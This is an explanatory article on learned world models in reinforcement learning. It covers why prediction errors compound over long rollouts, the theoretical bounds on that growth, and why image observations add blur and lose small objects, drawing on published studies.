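# Why learned world models struggle with long horizons and image observations, and how researchers work around it

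## What is a learned world model, and what is it used for?

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. It takes the agent's past observations and actions, along with a choice of next actions, and outputs future observations, states or rewards. Researchers build world models mainly so that an agent can try out actions in the model before taking them, or practise on simulated experience when real experience is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect.

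The term has no settled meaning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that people in video generation, robotics and several other fields build "world models" without agreeing on what one should predict. The definition above comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

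### An agent at a ball game

In Pong, an early video game, two paddles knock a ball back and forth across the screen. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks to control one of the paddles, and to play six other Atari 2600 games, from the screen alone.

At each time step, the agent receives an *observation*, here an image of 210 by 160 pixels, and picks an *action* (up, down or stay). The game then returns the next image and a *reward*, which is a single number. Mnih and colleagues used the change in the score as the reward. In Pong, this is +1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when the agent misses it, and 0 for the long stretches in between. A *policy* is the rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what it has observed.

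A good policy earns a high *return*, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. If the ball needs 60 steps to cross the court, a point at the end of that flight counts for about 0.55 of a point now when γ = 0.99. When γ = 0.9, it counts for about 0.002, so the agent has almost no reason to prepare for it.

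A *value function* estimates the return that the agent can expect from a given situation. When the ball is heading for a corner that the paddle can no longer reach, the reward is still 0, but the value has already dropped. Mnih and colleagues used a variant called the action-value function, which scores each available action in the current situation so that the agent can take the highest-scoring one.

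### The state and the picture of it

The true *state* of an environment is everything about the present that affects what happens next. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory completely describe the state of a game. The agent receives only the screen image, which has 33,600 pixels but omits part of the state. One frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not its direction or speed. A ball moving towards the agent's paddle can produce the same image as one moving away, though the two call for different moves. This condition is called *partial observability*.

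The remedy is some form of memory. Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames at once, so that motion appeared as a change of position. This is mostly enough for simple games. Hausknecht and Stone examined 49 Atari games and could not identify one that remained ambiguous given four frames.

Four frames don't help if the missing information left the screen before the first of them. Hausknecht and Stone created such cases with Flickering Pong, a version of Pong that blanks the whole screen at each step with probability one half. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory vector from each step to the next, and showed it one frame at a time. It played well, and some of its internal units responded to events that no single frame can show, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. The problem is harder for a robot with a camera, because a cup behind a box may stay out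 of view for minutes.

### Encoder, latent state, dynamics model, decoder

A world model for images usually starts with an *encoder*, a network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers. The model uses these numbers to build a *latent state*, a compact learned vector (or set of tokens) that summarizes the whole history of observations. In Pong, a good latent state would contain the positions of the paddles and the ball, and the ball's velocity. The *dynamics model* takes the latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state, often along with the reward. A *decoder* turns a latent state back into an image.

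In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a world model for a car-racing game seen from above. Their encoder reduced each frame to 32 numbers. A recurrent network then took those numbers, the action and its own memory vector, and produced a probability distribution over the next frame's 32 numbers. They used a distribution rather than a single best guess because, in many environments, the same action can have different outcomes.

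The 32 numbers describe only one frame, so the full latent state is those numbers plus the memory vector. Ha and Schmidhuber tested how much the memory vector improved a policy's score. A simple policy that received only the 32 numbers averaged 632 over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 251, and wobbled through the sharper corners. The same kind of policy with access to the memory vector as well averaged 906, with a standard deviation of 21, above the 900 points that count as solving the game. Adding a layer to the frame-only policy raised its average only to 788.

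The decoder matters mostly during training, when it and the encoder learn together to reproduce each frame. After training, the model can predict one latent state after another without generating images, and the decoder is mainly useful to people who want to see the predictions.

### One step and many steps

A dynamics model typically learns to make *one-step predictions*, which start from real observations and predict the next step. Each training example, taken from recorded play, contains a state, an action and what came next. Training adjusts the model until it gives that outcome high probability.

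A *rollout* applies the model repeatedly to its own outputs. Writing *f* for the model and a hat for a predicted state,

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+2} = f(\hat{s}_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+3} = f(\hat{s}_{t+2}, a_{t+2}), \dots$$

The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a world model predicts. The word can also mean the length of a plan or a task.

"Rollout" without qualification means a sequence of predictions in which the model receives only actions after the starting state. This is easy to confuse with running the model alongside the real game, where it predicts one frame, receives the true frame, corrects its latent state and predicts again. Both procedures can produce a thousand predictions in a row, but the corrected model never has to predict more than one step before receiving a true frame. Ha and Schmidhuber ran their racing model both ways.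 While the car drove on the real track, every new frame updated the latent state. In what they called a dream, they sampled each next latent state from the model and fed it back in as if it were a real observation. Good predictions under constant correction are weak evidence that the model will predict well in a dream, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which procedure produced it.

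### Playing without a model, and two ways of playing with one

The agent that Mnih and colleagues built is *model-free*. It learned action values directly from 10 million frames of play, without predicting what the screen would show. This works, but as Murphy writes in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), model-free methods typically need a great many interactions to reach a performance that people reach in minutes. A world model can reduce the number of interactions needed. It learns how the game works from recorded steps, then generates further experience by computation.

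One use of the model is *planning at decision time*. Before each move in Pong, the agent would use the model to roll out several candidate action sequences, add up the predicted rewards for each, carry out only the first action of the best sequence, then look at the new frame and plan again. In an early example, Thrun, Moller and Linden's *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, a simulated robot arm approached a rolling ball. The method passed a plan of four actions through a chain of four copies of the learned model, scored the plan by the rewards the chain predicted, and improved it by gradient descent, making many small changes in whichever direction raised the score. The arm took a short cut to where the ball was going to be, whereas an arm that only reduced its distance to the ball at every step would have trailed behind it.

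Thrun and colleagues then changed the goal so that the arm had to approach the ball from above. The arm did so with the same model and no retraining, although they doubled the number of improvement steps. Murphy considers this flexibility the main advantage of planning at decision time, since one model can work with any reward function. The drawback is that planning is slow, because the search has to run again before every action.

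The other use is *imagination training*, also called background planning. The policy acts inside the model, and a learning algorithm uses the resulting rollouts to improve it. Most of the computation happens before the real game starts, so the policy can respond immediately during play. The Dreamer family of agents works this way, while MuZero, a system for board games and Atari, combines a learned policy with search at decision time.

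In a second experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the agent must dodge fireballs for as long as possible. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, fitted a world model to them, and trained the policy entirely inside that model. In the real game, the best policy survived about 1,100 steps on average, above the 750 required to solve the task.

That result depended heavily on the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the model's samples are. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the dream never fired. Policies trained there came close to the maximum of 2,100 steps in the dream but lasted only 193 steps in the real game, slightly fewer than random play. Researchers call it *model exploitation* when a policy scores well in the model by relying on the model's mistakes. Raising the temperature made the dream harder and produced better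 policies, the best of which averaged 918 steps in the dream and 1,092 in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found that temperature by testing policies in the real game, so they did not rely on the dream alone.

### From Dyna to "World Models"

Both uses are decades old. Sutton's 1990 paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, a design that applies the same learning rule to real steps and to hypothetical steps drawn from a learned model. In a small maze, with 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, the agent generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. The survey *Reinforcement Learning*, by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, reports that in another maze Dyna needed 62,000 steps of experience where a standard model-free method needed 531,000, but used roughly six times the computation. Dyna's setting was easy for a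 learned model because the agent received the true state, and because each hypothetical experience was a single step, so the model never had to predict from its own output.

Around the same time, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* proposed a recurrent network that predicts all of an agent's inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and helps train a second network to act. It was meant for cases where the current input alone is not enough. In one test, the second network had to balance a pole on a cart without velocity information. Balancing times rose from about 25 steps to more than 1,000 in some trials, though the best results came when exact equations replaced the learned model. Ha and Schmidhuber presented their 2018 paper as a distillation of this line of work, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits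 it as the first to make training in a latent dream work at scale from pixels.

### What a long rollout would buy

When the ball leaves the opponent's paddle in Pong, it takes 60 steps to reach the agent's side. An agent that looks only four steps ahead will predict a reward of zero for every plan it considers, so it has no basis for choosing between them. A 60-step rollout lets it tell the plans apart, because some end with the paddle in the right place and others with a lost point. The agent can compare hundreds of plans in the model without losing any real points. This is much more valuable for a robot or a car, where a bad plan may break something.

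A value function can partly replace a long rollout by estimating the reward that would follow a short one, a technique known as *bootstrapping*. But this estimate is also learned, is tied to one reward function, and is least reliable in situations unlike those the agent has encountered. A long, accurate rollout would show where an untried plan leads, even for a goal nobody had considered when the model was trained.

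Thrun and colleagues listed their method's inability to account for effects beyond the look-ahead as a crucial limitation, but they also advised against looking far ahead with a model whose error is large. In a rollout, each prediction becomes the next input, so errors tend to grow. This *compounding error* is the main reason accurate long rollouts are hard to get.

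## Why do small errors grow when a model is fed its own predictions?

Suppose a world model for Pong predicts the ball's next position well, missing by only a hundredth of the court's width. In a rollout, the model then predicts the following step from that slightly wrong position. This second prediction can enlarge, shrink or preserve the old error, and it also adds a new one. How long the rollout stays useful depends mostly on how the old error changes.

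### A bound on the error after H steps

Assume that the environment is deterministic, so each state and action lead to exactly one next state. Write *f* for the model, as before, and *f*\* for the real environment. The *one-step error* ε is the largest distance between the model's prediction and the true next state, over all states and actions. The *Lipschitz constant* L is the largest factor by which the model can stretch the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both:

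$$\|f(s,a) - f(s',a)\| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

Let $e_t$ be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after t steps. To bound the next error, compare both with a third point, the prediction that the model would have made from the true state:

$$e_{t+1} \le \underbrace{\|f(\hat{s}_t,a_t) - f(s_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{old error, stretched}} + \underbrace{\|f(s_t,a_t) - f^*(s_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{new error}} \le L\,e_t + \epsilon$$

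The rollout starts from a true state, so $e_0 = 0$. The error is then at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps,

$$e_H \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

With ε = 0.01, on a court one unit wide, the bound works out as follows:

| L | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

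At L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.1, however long the rollout, because old errors shrink as new ones arrive. At L = 1, errors add up. At L = 1.1, they grow exponentially, and by step 50 the first error alone can exceed the width of the court.

Improving one-step accuracy helps much less when the bound grows exponentially than when it grows linearly. At L = 1.1, the bound passes one court width at step 26, and halving ε to 0.005 delays this only to step 32. At L = 1, the same improvement would double the usable horizon from 100 steps to 200.

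*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of this bound for random environments. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. The proof works whether the earlier error passes through the model or the real environment, so the smaller of their two Lipschitz constants applies. The bound is tight for deterministic linear models.

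Making a model smoother doesn't make it safe in every environment, because it can increase the one-step error ε. If the environment multiplies every difference between states by 1.1 and the model multiplies it by 0.9, the two can stay within 0.01 of each other only over a range of states 0.1 wide. Over a wider range, the model's one-step error must exceed 0.01 somewhere.

### What makes a system stretch errors

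In some systems, called *contractive*, nearby states move closer together over time. Two marbles released at slightly different points in a bowl both come to rest at the bottom, and friction removes any difference in their speeds. A model of the bowl can therefore make a small error at every step and still predict the end point well.

Dynamics that pull nearby states apart are *expansive*. A pole balanced on its end is a simple example, since slight leans to the left and right make it fall in opposite directions. Contact between objects can separate nearby states within a single step. If two balls in Pong travel one pixel apart, one may hit the end of the paddle and bounce back while the other goes past and loses the point. The Lipschitz constant is nearly useless here because the stretching is slight almost everywhere but enormous at the paddle's edge, and if the dynamics are truly discontinuous,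 no finite constant exists.

Asadi and colleagues give a milder example, in which an agent moves on a grid with obstacles. Two squares are next to each other, and one has a wall above it. An agent that tries to move up advances from the open square but stays put in the other, so two positions that were one square apart end up two squares apart.

In a chaotic system, such as the weather or a double pendulum, small errors keep growing from step to step while the states stay within a limited range. An error that starts at a thousandth of that range and doubles at every step is as large as the range after ten steps. Even the exact equations could not predict far ahead from an imperfect measurement of the starting state, so training cannot remove this limit.

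### Inputs outside the training data

The recursion assumes the same ε for every input, but training only lowers the average error on recorded states. A few steps into a rollout, the model's input may be a state that no recording contains, such as a ball smeared over two positions or sunk halfway into a paddle. The training data contains no correct prediction for that input, so the next error can be far larger than any error on real data.

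This mismatch between training inputs and rollout inputs is a form of *distribution shift*, and it can cause failure separately from stretching. Even though the real bowl is contractive, a model of the marble can predict that it flies out if an early error takes the prediction to a state not covered by the training data. A model of a double pendulum could be equally accurate in every possible state and still fail after a few seconds, because the pendulum's dynamics stretch small errors.

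Distribution shift is easy to overlook in the derivation above because the new error is the model's error at the *true* state, where it probably has data. The shift instead affects L, since nothing in training prevents the model from greatly amplifying differences between states just outside the data. We can also derive the bound by passing the old error through the real environment. L then belongs to the environment, and ε becomes the model's error at the *predicted* state, which may be large. A low error on held-out recordings doesn't bound the model's L in the first derivation or ε in the second.

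*Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) shows this effect on intensive-care records. Several models received the first half of a patient's stay and then predicted eight steps from their own outputs, with the recorded drug doses supplied throughout. The patients came from the same population as the training data, so only the models' own errors could make their inputs drift from that data. The error of the best model, PhysioWorld, rose from 8.52 at the first step to 10.28 at the eighth. Some of that rise would occur without feedback, because a patient's condition is harder to predict further ahead.

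Slow error growth can be misleading. In the same comparison, the errors of a model trained with a method called CORAL also grew slowly, but its predictions had collapsed towards the average patient. The errors of two other methods diverged.

Changing the policy also shifts the model's inputs away from its training data. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) trained a model on data from one policy, then kept improving the policy and measured the model's error without retraining it. The error rose as the policy moved away from the original one. With more training data, the error started lower and rose more slowly. Policy improvement causes an especially harmful shift because it favours states where the model's mistakes inflate the reward, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom dream.

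Collecting fresh data with the new policy reduces this kind of shift. One way to address the model's own errors is to train it on its own outputs. This matters most for models that generate every frame.

### One-step training puts the weight in the wrong places

The usual training loss is the average one-step error over recorded transitions, so every transition counts equally. But some errors affect a distant prediction much more than others, because each later step stretches or shrinks the errors before it. If each step stretches errors by a factor of 1.1, an error in the first step of a 50-step rollout adds about 107 times as much to the final error as an error of the same size in the last step.

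In Pong, for example, a ball takes 60 steps to cross the court, so bounces make up a small share of the data. If the model gets the angle of a bounce slightly wrong, the next frame is off by a fraction of a pixel, and the loss hardly changes. Sixty steps later, the ball arrives at the wrong end of the paddle's range. A model with limited capacity or data can't fit every transition perfectly, and one-step training may trade accuracy at the bounces for slightly sharper predictions of free flight.

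A model with lower one-step error can therefore produce worse long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three saved versions of LeWorldModel, a world model for planning, on a navigation task. Their one-step errors were 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116, where 1 is the error from assuming that nothing moves. On distant goals, with the larger of two step limits, planning with these versions succeeded in 80%, 14% and 26% of cases, respectively. The two more accurate versions did worse than random actions, although one-step accuracy had predicted planning success well for nearby goals. The evidence is limited to three versions on one task, and the agents failed by overshooting, which the planner may have partly caused. Still, the result shows that one-step error is not a safe way to choose a model for long plans.

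### From wrong states to wrong returns

An agent cares about errors in the predicted state because they lead to errors in the predicted return. Suppose that moving the state by some distance changes the reward by no more than that distance. The reward error at each step is then at most $e_t$, and adding up the discounted errors gives a bound on the error in the return. This is the second main theorem of Asadi and colleagues, in its simplest form:

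$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}$$

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 9.1 for L = 0.9 and 99 for L = 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so a bound of 99 is nearly useless. For L = 1.1 there is no bound, because γL is greater than 1 and errors grow faster than the discount shrinks them.

This calculation assumes that the agent knows the true reward function. Usually the agent learns the reward function too, using real states, but in a rollout it has to apply that function to predicted states that may never occur. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats this failure as related to, but distinct from, rollout error and credits the analysis to Talvitie.

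An older line of theory avoids the Lipschitz constant. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, studied an agent in an environment with N separate states, which it models by counting how often each action leads to each state. They wanted to know how accurate the counts must be before the agent can trust the returns it computes from them. Their *simulation lemma* gives a sufficient condition. For the return of every policy over T steps to be within a tolerance τ of the truth, it is enough that the error in each transition probability and each reward is at most of the order of

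$$\left(\frac{\tau}{N\,T\,G}\right)^2$$

where G is the largest possible return over T steps.

The proof first sets aside paths that include a very unlikely transition, because they contribute little to the return. On the remaining paths, a small absolute error in a probability is also a small percentage error, and T such errors compound to a modest total. Because G can grow in proportion to T, doubling the horizon can require 16 times the accuracy and, by the lemma's companion result on sampling, 256 times as many visits to each state. Both requirements grow polynomially with the horizon rather than exponentially.

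The exponential disappears because the lemma compares probabilities and ignores distances. Most later versions use *total variation*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Passing two distributions through the same transition rule never increases their total variation, even in a chaotic system. The recursion therefore holds with L = 1, and the error after H steps is at most the smaller of Hε and 1. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) states this bound in a short lemma.

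The simulation lemma's drawback is its very strict definition of error. If a deterministic model predicts the ball's position even slightly wrong, the predicted and true distributions do not overlap, and the one-step error is already 1, the maximum. Asadi and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance for this reason. The lemma works much better for environments with a manageable number of states, or with enough randomness that predictions overlap, than for exact positions.

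Discounting turns the sum Hε into a bound on the return. An error of up to tε affects the reward at step t, and the discounted sum of those errors is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, t\,\epsilon = \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. It is squared because errors accumulate over that many steps and also distort the rewards of that many steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this quadratic growth as a major problem for model learning.

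Theorem 4.1 of Janner and colleagues adds the effect of a changing policy. Write h for the effective horizon, and let η be the policy's true return and η̂ its return in the model. Then

$$\eta \ge \hat{\eta} - C, \qquad C = 2\,h\,r_{\max}\,\big[\,2\epsilon_\pi + \gamma h\,(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)\,\big]$$

Here $\epsilon_m$ is the model's expected one-step error on states that the data-collecting policy visits, $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference between that policy and the new one, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Both $\epsilon_m$ and $\epsilon_\pi$ are measured in total variation. If a change to the policy raises its return in the model by more than the penalty C, its true return must also improve.

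With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, a model error of 1% and no policy shift, the effective horizon is 100 and the penalty is 2 × 100 × 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 = 198. The maximum return is only 100, so even a policy with a perfect score in the model is guaranteed a true return of just −98 or more, which is uninformative because returns can't be negative. A policy shift of 1% raises the penalty to 598. With γ = 0.9 and no shift, the same model error gives a penalty of only 1.8 against a maximum return of 10, so the problem comes from combining a long horizon with an ordinary amount of error. Janner and colleagues call their own analysis overly pessimistic, and then derive a bound for short rollouts that start from real states.

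The penalty of 198 is partly due to slack in the proof. A factor of two allows for negative rewards, and without it the penalty is 99, as in the simulation lemma. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) removes another source of slack. The standard argument adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total reaches 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. At least 99% of the overlap remains after each step, so their estimate of the misplaced probability approaches 100% but never exceeds it. Their bound for the same example is 49.7.

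Lobel and Parr also give an example that reaches the bound, so it can't be tightened without further assumptions. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, for a return of 100. In the model, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state that gives no reward from then on. The model is 99% right at every step but predicts a return of 50.3. An agent trained in an imperfect model can fall short of the best possible policy's return by up to twice the bound, which in this example is nearly the full 100.

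### How the theory compares with measured errors

Worst cases may be rare, so it matters how close real rollouts come to the bounds. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) introduces and tests a bound that extends the work of Asadi and colleagues to learned rewards and lets the policy react to the predicted state. A wrong state then leads to a wrong action, which adds to the next error. If the environment's Lipschitz constant is $L_f$ and the policy's is $L_\pi$, the stretching factor per step becomes $L_f(1 + L_\pi)$.

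The bound held in all 525 configurations that Timor and colleagues tried, which was expected because they had proved it and built the tests to meet its conditions. The gap between the bound and the actual error in return is more informative. The bound was a median of 29 times the actual error on a standard family of linear control problems and 286 times on a set of synthetic environments, though it was almost exact in a few configurations.

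Much of this slack comes from assuming the worst at every step. For a Pong ball in free flight, with its position and velocity as the state, one step adds the velocity to the position, which can stretch a difference between two states by a factor of up to 1.62. Multiplying that factor over 60 steps gives more than three trillion. The actual stretch is about 60, because an error in velocity adds the same amount to the position error at each step.

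Another experiment by Timor and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used their bound to derive a formula for dividing a data budget between dynamics samples and reward samples. With worst-case Lipschitz constants, the formula's ratio was off from the best one by a factor of about 2,000 on linear control problems. On a separate set of nonlinear test cases, they replaced those constants with the measured sensitivity of the return to model errors, and the ratio was typically off by about 6%. Measuring that sensitivity requires evaluating the policy under altered versions of the dynamics, which may be impractical for a large model.

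The bound also requires $\gamma L_f(1 + L_\pi)$ to be less than 1. Because of the discount, a loop of policy and environment that stretches errors only slightly can still meet this condition. Timor and colleagues leave open the cases that fail it, including every loop that stretches errors faster than the discount shrinks them, where a guarantee would be most useful. The condition also excludes some harmless systems. Suppose the state grows by 10% per step and the policy pushes back by half the state's size. Together they shrink any error to 0.6 of its size at each step, but the formula treats the policy's reaction as a further source of error and gives a factor of 1.65 before discounting.

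How fast prediction errors grow can depend on the stability of the system being modeled. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks on simple linear systems with three state variables and controlled whether disturbances died out or grew. When disturbances died out quickly, the prediction error rose briefly and then levelled off. As the systems approached instability, accuracy fell rapidly. Once the systems were unstable, the errors diverged so fast that plotting them was impractical.

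A single step of these stable systems could still multiply some differences by well over 1. In those cases the basic bound would grow exponentially, but the measured errors levelled off. Whether errors kept growing depended on whether differences died out over many steps.

Lambert and colleagues also tested other possible causes. More random noise in the system raised the error without making it grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had little effect on the growth rate as long as the researchers kept the system equally stable, though an image contains far more than 81 values. The choice of network mattered less than the system did, and the ranking of networks changed from one simulated robot to another.

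In many of Lambert and colleagues' simulated tasks, the error eventually levelled off, but usually after the predictions had become useless for control. Error can level off because the prediction no longer tracks the true state while both stay within the same limited range. As a check, they included a "model" that always predicts zero. It was highly competitive at long horizons by their error measure, even though it would be worthless for choosing actions.

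Later measurements also show errors growing rapidly in some models and staying flat in others. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), the error of a model called MoSim was fairly low at short horizons and then grew exponentially, while the errors of three other models grew much less. MoSim predicts each state from the previous one alone, which may make it less able to recover from a mistake. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell at longer horizons, probably because the object came to rest and was easy to predict.

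A model's design can keep its predictions from growing explosively without making them accurate. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes a model that predicts the change in the state and uses layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed overall size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its distance from the starting point can grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. The paper reports that this greatly reduced compounding error in long rollouts. However, the limit restricts only how far the prediction moves, so a rollout can still head in the wrong direction.

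In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) studied models whose state is a network of connected nodes. They estimated an amplification factor for each of seven network shapes, ranging from about 9 to 225. In the typical run, the error changed little between 4 and 32 steps, and any increase was a few per cent at most. If errors had multiplied by the estimated factors at every step, the predictions would have been worthless almost at once.

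Even so, 5 of their 21 runs diverged, and the amplification factor did not predict which ones. The factor was 24 on networks with a few heavily connected hubs, where all three runs diverged, and 225 on fully connected networks, where none did. This is probably because the factor rises with the number of connections, whereas a standard model of this type reduces each neighbour's influence when a node has many neighbours.

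## What do images add to the difficulty?

Four numbers describe a Pong ball's position and velocity, and a model that predicts them can go wrong within a few dozen steps. Predicting the screen instead adds four problems. A loss measured in pixels gives small objects little weight, and it favours blurred images when the future is uncertain. A single image leaves out part of the state, so the model must retain information from earlier frames. Predicting each frame also takes a lot of computation, much of which may go to irrelevant scenery.

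### Pixel losses measure area, not importance

Many image-based world models learn from a *reconstruction loss*, a penalty for failing to reproduce the pixels of the observation. A common choice is the squared error, which is the squared difference between the predicted and true brightness of each pixel, summed over all pixels.

Suppose a video game frame of 84 by 84 pixels is black except for a white ball of 2 by 2 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A model that erases the ball is wrong by 1 at four pixels, so its loss, the summed squared error, is 4. A model that keeps the ball but gets the brightness of all 7,056 pixels wrong by 0.024 has about the same loss (7,056 × 0.024² ≈ 4), even though a person would not notice that error and the game is unplayable without the ball.

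A network with limited capacity will tend to use it on large areas of the image. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) makes the same point about robot scenes, where ignoring a small but important part of the state barely increases the model's error.

Oh, Guo and colleagues made some of the earliest long predictions of game video in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (2015). They recorded about 500,000 frames from each of five games and trained networks to predict the next full-colour frame from earlier frames and the player's action. When the networks ran on their own outputs, the videos looked reasonable for 30 to 500 steps, depending on the game, but the networks handled small objects badly, such as the bullets in Space Invaders. Oh and colleagues said this was because a missing bullet causes only a tiny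 squared error.

They also trained a network that did not receive the action. It predicted the other objects but lost track of the one the player controls. The controlled object covers so few pixels that the network's squared error over 100 steps was still only slightly worse than the full models' in every game except Seaquest.

The difference was much larger when a trained controller, a copy of Mnih and colleagues' agent, had to play using predicted frames instead of real ones. The controller scored far better over long rollouts with the full models than with the one that ignored actions. In three of the five games, it still played much better than chance when the full models ran for 100 steps between true frames.

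One remedy is to give important pixels more weight in the loss. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) does this for a controller that steers by camera, emphasizing the pixels that affect the controller's action. A second loss term penalizes reconstructed images that would change that action. This method requires a finished controller, because an agent that is still learning to act can't yet identify which pixels matter.

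### Uncertain futures turn into blur

Now suppose the white ball lands on a peg and bounces left or right with equal chance. The squared error depends on what the model predicts:

| Predicted frame | Loss if the ball goes left | Loss if it goes right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White ball on the left | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| No ball | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Half-bright ball on each side | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a ball in a video game is equally likely to move to either of two separate places, and a model is trained to predict the next frame with the lowest squared pixel error. Drawing the ball in one of the two places gives the same average error as leaving it out. The prediction with the lowest average error is the average of the two possible frames, which has a faint ball in both places and never occurs in the game.

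In a rollout, this picture becomes the next input. Suppose there are two more rows of pegs below the half-bright balls. A model that handled faint balls perfectly would keep averaging. After the second bounce it would show three balls with brightness 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and after the third, four balls with brightness 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. These frames are correct as averages, but they contain no white ball, so a policy that has learned to hit one has no target.

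A real model may do worse, since each training frame contained exactly one white ball. It might remove the two faint patches as noise at the second step. Its input at the third step would then be an empty screen, with nothing to indicate a ball. Or it might restore both patches to full brightness and continue with two balls.

Training on longer rollouts still favors blurry predictions. Oh and colleagues trained their networks first on single steps, then on rollouts of three and five steps, so that the networks learned to predict from their own outputs. But at every step, the average of the possible futures still gives the lowest expected squared error. In practice, networks don't always predict that average. In Seaquest, where new objects enter at random from either side, the networks drew new objects with plausible shapes and movements, though not necessarily the ones that appeared in the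 real game.

### Sampling one future instead of averaging them

To avoid blur, a model can pick one possible future at random and render it sharply. Researchers have mainly done this with stochastic latents, discrete tokens and diffusion.

With *stochastic latents*, the model draws random values at each step and adds them to the latent state, which the decoder turns into a frame. One draw might put a white ball on the left and another on the right. DreamerV3, a widely used version of the Dreamer agent, draws 32 variables that can each take 32 values. These draws have to be consistent with each other. If one variable records whether there is a ball on the left and another whether there is one on the right, independent draws will give two balls or none half of the time. The model can learn to avoid this by storing the ball's position in a single variable. Sampling also cannot restore a ball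 that the encoder never recorded, and the encoder usually still learns from a pixel loss.

Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe, an early Atari system with discrete latents, in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019). According to Kim's *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), SimPLe models sequences of these latents with a recurrent network. The SimPLe paper also introduced the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows an agent 100,000 interactions per game, or roughly two hours of play.

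IRIS, a world model from 2023, encodes each frame as a fixed number of *discrete tokens* from a learned vocabulary. A transformer then predicts the tokens one at a time, as a language model predicts words. Each token depends on those before it, so if the model has already placed a ball on the left, it can avoid placing the same ball on the right.

Rounding an image to tokens from a limited vocabulary discards information, and small objects are easily lost. More tokens per frame preserve more detail, but each one takes another pass through the network. With 16 tokens per frame, a 20-frame rollout takes 320 sequential passes, compared with 20 at one token per frame.

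Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) built DIAMOND, a *diffusion model*, in response to such losses. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over several passes until a clear frame remains. DIAMOND works from the pixels of previous frames without first compressing them into a latent state. This can matter a great deal in a game like Asterix, where objects to collect and objects to avoid have the same colour and similar shapes.

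Diffusion needs several network passes per frame, and its usual training loss is still a squared error over pixels, so errors on small objects still add little to the loss. Kim also considers diffusion world models weak at long-term dependencies. The more recent DreamerV4 (2025) applies a form of diffusion to compressed latents and generates frames in real time.

Compression can preserve small details. Kim trained one encoder on 26 Atari games, reducing each frame of 64 by 64 pixels to 512 continuous numbers. The decoded frames still showed the tiny eggs in Alien, the exact positions of broken bricks in Breakout, and the differences between objects in Asterix. Kim's training loss compared images by their pixels and, through a perceptual term, by the features that an image-recognition network finds in them. This evidence comes from looking at reconstructed frames, and reconstructing a frame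 is much easier than predicting one.

### The model has to remember what it cannot see

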